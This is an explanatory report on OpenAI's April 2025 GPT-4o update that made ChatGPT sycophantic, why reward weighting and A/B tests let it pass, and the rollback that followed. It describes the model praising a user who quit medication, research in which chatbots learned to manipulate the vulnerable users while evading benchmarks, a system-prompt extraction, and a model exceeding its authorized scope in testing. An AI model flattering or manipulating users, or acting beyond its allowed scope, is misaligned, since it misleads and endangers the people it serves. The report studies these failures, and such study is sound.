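# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and OpenAI's estimates of mental-health crises among ChatGPT users

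## How ChatGPT models were updated and tested in early 2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too much, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the short statement OpenAI published after the withdrawal. In October 2025, the company published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal planning or heavy emotional attachment to the chatbot in a given week. Judging either episode requires knowing how OpenAI changes a model already in use, how it tests the model before release, and how it measures conversations that nobody reads.

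### Mainline updates

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and then kept updating the model under the same name. It calls these changes mainline updates. The fullest public account of them is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, which reports five major updates in the model's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have six dated entries for the same period, so presumably OpenAI did not consider one of them major.

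Some of the release notes give little detail. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version that users "tend to prefer" but said it could not explain exactly how the replies differed, because measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. The January 2025 entry mentions more up-to-date knowledge and more emoji. In March, the company reported "fuzzy" improvements, saying early testers felt that the model better understood what they meant.

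Each update involves a new round of post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI starts with a base model pre-trained on an enormous body of writing. The model first undergoes supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them, and training makes higher-rated kinds of response more likely and lower-rated kinds less likely.

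The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for a reply. OpenAI uses several at once, covering whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. OpenAI judges whether users like a reply partly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

The signals can disagree, so the weight given to each matters. OpenAI's post gives no weights or formula, but the simplest scheme is a weighted sum. As a made-up example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the frank reply scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If correctness carries 40% and approval 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66. Changing the weights is enough to favor flattery, even if the scorers stay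 the same and no one tells the model to flatter.

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, so the final checks must catch any problems that arise only from the combination. The company can also adjust a model more quickly and easily by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the system prompt has a more limited effect on replies than post-training does.

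### Sycophancy and the rule against it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a user who has two months' rent saved and has never worked in a café might ask for an honest opinion on their plan to resign on Monday and open one. A sycophantic model might reply, "This is so brave. Most people only dream about it, and you're actually doing it!" A better reply might combine some excitement with a question about how the user will pay the rent in the third month.

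The sycophantic reply contains no obvious factual error, which makes the behaviour hard to test. Research on sycophancy started with easier cases, in which a user states a belief that researchers can check against a known answer. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) extended the idea to requests for advice and support. One of its tests used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across eight models, replies affirmed the poster's behaviour in 42% of cases where human judges had deemed it inappropriate.

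*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim, from sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user directly. The analysis covers only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise ignorance could be mistaken for sycophancy.

A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and was just humiliated for it. Agreeing that the earth is flat would be sycophantic, but lecturing on physics while ignoring the humiliation would be a different mistake, which they call the paternalism trap. They tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations, each with five user messages and five replies. Under sustained pressure, the models yielded to the user or, when instructed to put accuracy first,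 replied coldly. The problem is therefore still unsolved in 2026, and a developer who tracks only a sycophancy score could make replies worse while the score improves.

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy well before the April update. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the Model Spec as the document that defines how the company wants its models to behave. The April 11, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) contains a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this section, the facts in a reply to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing or stance. When users want a critique of their work, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. In one mild example of a violation, the model compliments a user's haiku but doesn't mention that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

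By February 2025 OpenAI had also begun to collect prompts that test how well models follow each principle in the Spec. But OpenAI acknowledged in May that none of the evaluations in its deployment process specifically tracked sycophancy.

### The checks before a release

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model would be. These tests are good at detecting lost ability. For example, staff can give every version the same mathematics problems and see whether the score drops. The tests rarely catch faults that nobody thought to write a prompt for, and a set of single questions will miss a fault that builds up over a long conversation.

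Experts inside the company also spend a lot of time talking to each candidate model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, and they judge whether the model feels helpful and respectful. A person can notice an odd tone without looking for it, so this check has the best chance of catching a fault that has no metric yet. But it produces only the impressions of a few people, which are hard to weigh against good quantitative test results.

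Safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI says they focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user, and also tested high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. They can catch a model that helps someone do damage or gives a dangerous answer to a direct question. The café owner's case falls outside most of these tests because there is no attacker and the person at risk is the one asking. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, it also checked whether they could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

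In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave before release. OpenAI did this for frontier models and for risky new ways of using a model, such as GPT-4o's voice feature. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases from March to June 2024. Red teaming can find unanticipated faults. Testing of the voice feature, for example, revealed rare cases in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI also saw early testers use language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances seemed benign but called for more study.

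However, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that models often change in production, so red-team findings may not hold for an updated system. Mainline updates are one such change. An adjustment to the personality of a model already in service also does not clearly fit either of the categories that called for red teaming.

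The remaining check is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small share of users the new version and compares their overall thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies side by side, and patterns of use with those of other users. This is the only check on the list that involves ordinary users in their own conversations, and it should catch faults that annoy them, such as muddled or unhelpful answers. It is poorly suited to catching faults that people enjoy, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a reply helped the user or merely pleased them, and it doesn't reflect advice that goes wrong a month later.

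### Counting users and counting replies

After releasing a model, OpenAI can study production traffic, which is real users' conversations with the model. It can use this traffic to estimate the prevalence of a given sign, meaning the share of users or messages that show it in a given period. There are too many conversations for human reviewers to read, so the estimates rely on classifiers, which are automated systems that label whether a message or conversation shows the sign.

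Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automated classifiers for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier is a written question, such as whether the assistant's message uses a pet name like "honey", that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. The researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, with no human reading the text. They expected some mistakes and presented the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, without claiming high precision for any single conversation.

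Three figures describe how a classifier errs:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real cases.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the sign that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

A test's recall and specificity can be very misleading when the sign it detects is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the post with the October estimates, compares such signs to a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a clinic tests a million people, of whom 100 are ill, with a test that has 99% recall and 99% specificity. The test finds 99 of the 100 but also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, is therefore just under 1%. Using the share of people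 flagged as an estimate of prevalence would give about 1% instead of the true 0.01%, a hundredfold overestimate.

Precision on a test set is a poor predictor of precision in live use. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, the classifier that detected unapproved voices in GPT-4o had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 for English. If unapproved voices are much rarer in live use than in the test set, precision will be lower in live use, even if the classifier works equally well.

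Classifiers also differ in whose words they label. Of the 20 more specific classifiers that Phang and colleagues used, twelve looked at the user's messages, six at the assistant's and two at an exchange between them. This matters because the number of troubled users and the number of bad replies can change independently. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis write to ChatGPT in one week and the model answers all of them well. If a worse model fails half of them the next week, the number of bad replies rises from zero, but the number of troubled users may stay at 1,000. The number of troubled users also doesn't show whether the chatbot caused anyone's distress, since people may well bring their troubles to it. A model can also flatter a contented user, which adds only to the count of bad replies.

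In August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users in early A/B tests of a GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o. These percentages come from a random sample of the assistant's replies and don't measure how users were feeling. In its October post, OpenAI estimated the share of users and messages with signs of a crisis, and separately reported how often the model's replies fell short of the company's guidelines.

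OpenAI's estimates include both the share of users who show signs of a crisis and the share of messages that contain such signs, which are easy to confuse. If someone sends 200 messages in a week and one shows a sign of crisis, that person counts in full towards the share of users, but only one of their 200 messages counts towards the share of messages.

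## The April 2025 update and why the tests passed it

The April update started as several separate attempts to improve how GPT-4o used user feedback, fresher data, and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and stored facts about a user. Engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, then narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Staff called the eventual winner HH. These details come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

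### What went wrong in training

In its May 2 post, OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to its reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't explain what the primary signal measured.

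Employees told the Times that several teams reviewed what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

In a variation on the earlier weighted-sum example, the two made-up scores come from the primary signal and user feedback. This version shows when one outweighs the other.

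| Toy example | Primary signal | User feedback | Total with weights 0.8/0.2 | Total with weights 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

If the primary signal has weight *w* and feedback has the rest, the honest reply scores 0.5 + 0.3*w* and the flattering reply scores 0.9 − 0.4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57, and below that weight training rewards the flattering reply more.

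This can happen without anyone lowering the primary signal's raw weight. Suppose engineers leave that weight at 1 and add feedback at 0.25. The primary signal then has 80% of the total weight, and the honest reply scores well above the flattering one. If they raise feedback's weight above 0.75, the primary signal's share drops below 4/7 and the flattering reply scores higher.

The example also shows how changes that each pass on their own can fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal's share starts at 0.8 and three changes each lower it by 0.08. Any two of them bring it to 0.64, and the honest reply still scores higher. All three bring it to 0.56, which puts the flattering reply ahead by less than 0.01. OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. But it didn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal, so that part of its account is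 hard to assess.

Whether a lead of 0.01 is harmless depends on how hard the training pushes for reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a standard formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under this formula, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving a reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the toy example with equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.05. If the model starts out giving each reply half the time, it flatters 62% of the time after training at *β* = 10 and 92% of the time at *β* = 50.

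According to Shapira and colleagues, light training increases sycophancy if, when the user is wrong, replies that agree earn more reward on average than replies that correct. Under heavier training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even when corrections earn more on average. A short trial run could therefore show no increase even if heavier training would cause one. The effect also depends on how often the model flatters before training. If the initial rate is 1%, training at *β* = 10 raises it to only 1.6%. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting replies were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

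Some of the fault may have been in the system prompt instead. The Georgetown brief also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, including an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI edited the prompt first and says this quickly reduced much of the harm, but it still withdrew the whole model, which suggests that the prompt was not the main problem.

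### User approval before April

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI was apparently using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But another form of user approval had shaped GPT-4o from the start. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the company's use of "user signals". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

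Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates. So OpenAI already had a year-old example of training that made people like a model more without making it much more capable, and the thumbs signal went further in the same direction.

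### What research had found about training on approval

Researchers had also published warnings about sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, tested which features of a reply predicted that human raters would prefer it. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was small, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6%.

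A preference model predicts which replies people will rate highly, and the same team tested the one used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the preference model scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the preference model increased Claude 2's tendency to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, but using the preference model to choose the best of several replies from an earlier model reduced some other kinds of sycophancy.

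Those ratings came from crowdworkers. About half a year before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to OpenAI's in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as substance abuse. The chatbot learned to encourage them in what they wanted to do, because they gave it a thumbs-up when it was supportive.

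The researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to win over in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The change would barely affect an average over all users. The experiment involved no real people, and the chatbot could read descriptions that called the vulnerable users gullible or dependent. The researchers say the result also held without such descriptions.

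*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, examined three collections of human preferences and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In all three, the preferred reply was most often just as agreeable as the other one. Where one reply was more agreeable, it won somewhat more often. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in an Anthropic collection, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (LM Arena's former name) and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which complicates the idea that people simply prefer flattery.

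The Chatbot Arena votes are the best comparison for ChatGPT because they come from real users of an open platform. In those votes, the gap grew to 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, compared with −2.3 points for the same kind of claim in the five-country collection. The Chatbot Arena gap was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. The average preference for agreement is weak, but ordinary users' votes seem to favor agreement in some of the cases where it does the most damage.

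In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on successive training checkpoints of three small open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

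This is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without any thumbs data, but weaker evidence about the April update. OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was suddenly worse than the last, and the models that Yang and colleagues studied learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies rather than from live user ratings. Still, every mainline update includes new supervised fine-tuning, so that stage may also have contributed to HH's sycophancy.

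In May 2025, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later sent 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were fictional and the messages were designed to provoke inappropriate agreement, so the figures don't measure how much memory affected ChatGPT, but they do make it more plausible that memory can worsen sycophancy.

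### How HH got through the checks

OpenAI says its offline evaluations of HH generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour. None of them measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was also working on sycophancy evaluations, and that Anthropic had built one in 2022.

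By late 2023, Sharma and colleagues had published their code and prompts for testing sycophancy, so OpenAI didn't need to invent its own sycophancy test. GPT-4 was one of the models they tested. One of their tests asks a model to comment on a poem, then asks again, adding that the user wrote it, and checks whether the feedback becomes more positive. HH's flattery was so blatant that a test like this would probably have caught it.

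A subtler fault might have passed even a sycophancy test. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on their manipulative chatbots and found that the scores often barely moved. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots scored no differently from the original model. Single-question tests would also miss many failures. In simulated conversations run by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the failures they cited came after the first reply.

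HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. This result may have added little evidence, because OpenAI had already trained HH partly on what users liked. In the toy example, the A/B test measures only the feedback column, where the flattering reply scores 0.9 and the honest one 0.5. A person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that a developer can teach a model to share users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and then "max out the score".

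The return rate can't distinguish people who come back because ChatGPT is useful from people who come back because it flatters them. Its apparent advantage as evidence is that people don't have to click on anything, and OpenAI treats it as a sign of quality. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", which is often true. Another person who worked on the model described the effect of user signals on engagement as a "wow" bump.

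The remaining check, the "vibe check", did turn up a problem. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off, and OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers had this impression. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It released HH, and later called this "the wrong call".

### Blind tests or an overruled warning?

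One explanation is that OpenAI's tests could not detect sycophancy, and its May 2 post mostly supports this. OpenAI says its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough, its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

The other explanation is that OpenAI had a warning and overruled it. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the expert testers' "vibe checks". A press commentary republished in the International Society for Presence Research's *Perils of presence* asked why a company would have expert testers if it did not value their judgment above the crowd's.

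The employees who spoke to the Times described a much more specific warning than OpenAI did. They said the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language, which is much the same complaint users made after the release. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem before the release.

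Both accounts could be literally true, because staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests. OpenAI admits that it had been discussing sycophancy risks in GPT-4o "for a while". But employees who talk to reporters after a failure may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and a company that ignored a warning has an interest in describing it as vague. It isn't public who made the decision or whether that person had seen the Slack discussion.

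Even by OpenAI's account, the lack of a test for sycophancy can't fully explain the release, because testers had noticed something and the company had to decide whether to launch anyway. But without such a test, the testers had no number to weigh against the A/B results, and OpenAI went with the performance metrics.

A sycophancy score would have helped, but OpenAI might have used it mostly to track progress, as it did with its hallucination and deception scores. Someone would also have needed the authority to stop the launch based on the score.

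On what is known, the expert testers' objection deserved at least a few more days of testing, since it concerned behaviour that the Model Spec prohibited and that no other check covered. OpenAI's decision to release the update still has a reasonable defence. Expert testers presumably dislike some updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped every time someone felt uneasy would release very little. The strength of this defence depends on how often the Model Behavior team raised objections and how often it was right, but OpenAI hasn't given either figure in its accounts of the incident.

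### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The May 2 post contained a longer list of changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
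- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go through an "alpha" phase first, in which users could volunteer to test them.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and better measure whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

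Alongside the last promise, OpenAI said it hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had announced it on X the day it was released, writing that it "improved both intelligence and personality".

### What happened afterwards

OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy evaluations. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the toy example with equal weights, penalizing the flattering reply by just over 0.05 is enough to make the honest reply score higher again. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic.

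On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), its successor gpt-5-main 0.052, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040. These scores don't show how HH would have done, since OpenAI had withdrawn it months earlier.

When a model is trained on a score, a good result on a similar score is weaker evidence that its behaviour has improved. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, adding safety data to the training made the chatbots look better on benchmarks without reducing the harmful behaviour by much. OpenAI also measured a drop of about 70% in live traffic, which is more reassuring than the offline result because real users wrote those messages.

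*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more. But ChatGPT-5 still averaged almost one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The audit also tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface in October 2025 and found that its behaviour had completely reversed since an earlier test in mid-August. Whatever the cause, this shows that a model's score at launch can be out of date within two months.

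OpenAI has also made tests for other kinds of behaviour. Its October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card introduced an evaluation set for emotional reliance, one of the topics the company had previously confined to research. In September 2026, OpenAI described a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed its authorized scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI built this test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Turning incidents into tests is sensible, but it doesn't catch unfamiliar faults before they cause harm. OpenAI has tried to address this weakness by replaying real conversations before release.

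The promise to rely less on short-term approval is harder to check. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. But the commercial pressure continued. The Times reported that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

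In December, Altman went further and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", giving the top spot on LM Arena as an example of a goal. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if it made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Altman didn't say that in the parts of the memo the Journal quotes. He believed the company had mitigated the worst effects, and a stronger feedback signal need not cause trouble if the signals that oppose flattery are strong enough. But OpenAI was again relying more on the kind of signal that had caused the trouble in April, and safety now depended heavily on tests that were only a few months old.

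The hardest promise to keep was to block a launch on qualitative evidence. That same December, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, Schechner and colleagues report. The reporters don't mention sycophancy or a failed safety check, so the decision didn't clearly break the promise, but it shows that executives could still put a release date ahead of staff objections. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* reports that by August 2026 Altman was acknowledging "missteps" and OpenAI was slowing down to fix problems exposed by its race for more powerful AI. A slower pace gives testers more time to find faults, but in May 2025 OpenAI had specifically promised to stop a launch if they objected, even when users liked the model.

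## Four days in public use, and the version that replaced it

OpenAI began rolling out HH on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. In Friday's release notes, OpenAI announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. By Saturday, Altman had conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

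OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. The company says it was clear by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Staff edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version first, overnight. Altman said on Tuesday that paying users, who still had HH, would get it later that day.

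OpenAI later credited Sunday's edit with removing much of the harm, but its staff promised less at the time. On Monday, McLaughlin called the edit an "antidote" but said only that GPT-4o should be "slightly better" for now, VentureBeat (2025) reported. The former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin explained that a new prompt doesn't remove sycophancy learned in training, because the tendency is in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its replies.

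### What users saw

Some of the replies that spread online were merely silly. One user described saving a toaster by diverting a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT answered that the choice showed what the user valued and was "not 'wrong'", just "revealing". Another user asked about their own IQ in ungrammatical, misspelled English and got an estimate of 130 to 145. A third complained that ChatGPT had become a flatterer. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ChatGPT replied that noticing this showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most."

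Other responses were alarming. When a user said they had stopped their medication and had a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* also covered this case. In a second medication example, the user's message showed clear signs of psychosis. They said they had left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

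The radio-signals message was a test prompt posted by an X account that often criticizes AI, so it isn't evidence that a person in that state received that answer. An editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured reply, according to a copy of the magazine's report posted on techyes. ChatGPT's replies vary between attempts and can depend on the user's settings, stored memories and earlier messages, which a screenshot may leave out. People also tend to post the worst reply they get.

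The screenshots therefore show only that HH could give such answers, not how often it did. Even an occasional "I'm proud of you" is a serious fault in reply to a message like the one about radio signals.

### Why the public caught it

Many users complained within hours. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a user listed some of the top-ranking Reddit posts from the previous 12 hours. One poster said it took fewer than six messages for the new model to accept them as a prophet sent by God. Another asked whether ChatGPT was "love bombing" them.

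Ordinary users quickly found the fault in HH, even though it had just passed an A/B test with ordinary users. One reason is that in an A/B test, the person who rates a flattering reply is the person it flatters. When someone posts a screenshot, thousands of people who aren't being flattered see the same reply and can judge it more coldly. Users can also compare replies, and being called unusually sharp means less to someone who learns that everyone else was told the same thing.

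Scale also matters because the public reacted to the worst conversations, which were too rare to show up in metrics that described the typical one. If one user in 10,000 gets a reply disturbing enough to post, an A/B test with 100,000 people would include ten such users, and their thumbs-down ratings would barely change the average. Among 500 million weekly users there would be 50,000, and a few dozen screenshots are enough to start a news story.

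Once the complaints had spread, many users also tested the model deliberately by pretending to be deluded or proposing terrible businesses. A follow-up article in VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a deliberately disgusting gag product genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. These users were in effect doing unpaid red teaming on an update that may not have been red teamed before release. People in the A/B test had no particular reason to try such prompts.

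The A/B test may still have been right about what users liked. The users who complained may well have been right but in the minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal" users hated HH, and Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* noted with concern that many people seemed to enjoy it. Jang, too, said that some users found the chattier, emoji-filled personality creative or even inspiring.

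Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for 72 hours in November 2023, called this kind of personality "the inevitable result" of shaping models with A/B tests. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since OpenAI later trained a much less sycophantic model without giving up A/B tests. But he was right that the problem went beyond one company's mistake.

The public could catch the flattery only because it was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. He expected later models to be harder to catch. If a model praised people only a little too readily, and only where the praise was plausible, users would have few funny screenshots to share.

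OpenAI can detect some faults without a public outcry. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. This method works only if there is a flag for the fault.

### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" but didn't say which one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version released in late March. The release notes fit this, because they describe reverting only "the most recent update", and the previous GPT-4o update is dated March 27. DeepLearning.AI's article instead names a version from November 2024, which is probably a mistake.

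GG was better than HH, but OpenAI's chief executive had just criticized it. Late on Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying." Hill and Valentino-DeVries take this to include GG, and "couple" is hard to read any other way. OpenAI started restoring GG the next day.

Going back to GG was reasonable as an emergency measure. It was already known to run reliably for hundreds of millions of people, and restoring an even older version carried its own risks. According to the Times, OpenAI also wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. What happened after the emergency is harder to defend. The release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 arrived in August, a May edit to the model's instructions so that it would call the image generator when asked for a picture.

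The table shows how long each version was ChatGPT's default model.

| Period in 2025 | Default version | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 to April 24 | GG | 4 weeks |
| April 25 to April 29 | HH | 4 days |
| April 29 to early August | GG | 14 weeks |

After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence she was one in the literal sense. One sensible answer shows little about GG. The sycophancy scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5 are more useful, since they include the "latest GPT-4o", which was presumably GG. It scored nearly three times as high as the model that replaced it. On this evidence, the rollback ended the most embarrassing behaviour but left a milder form in place for more than three months.

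### GPT-4o after GPT-5

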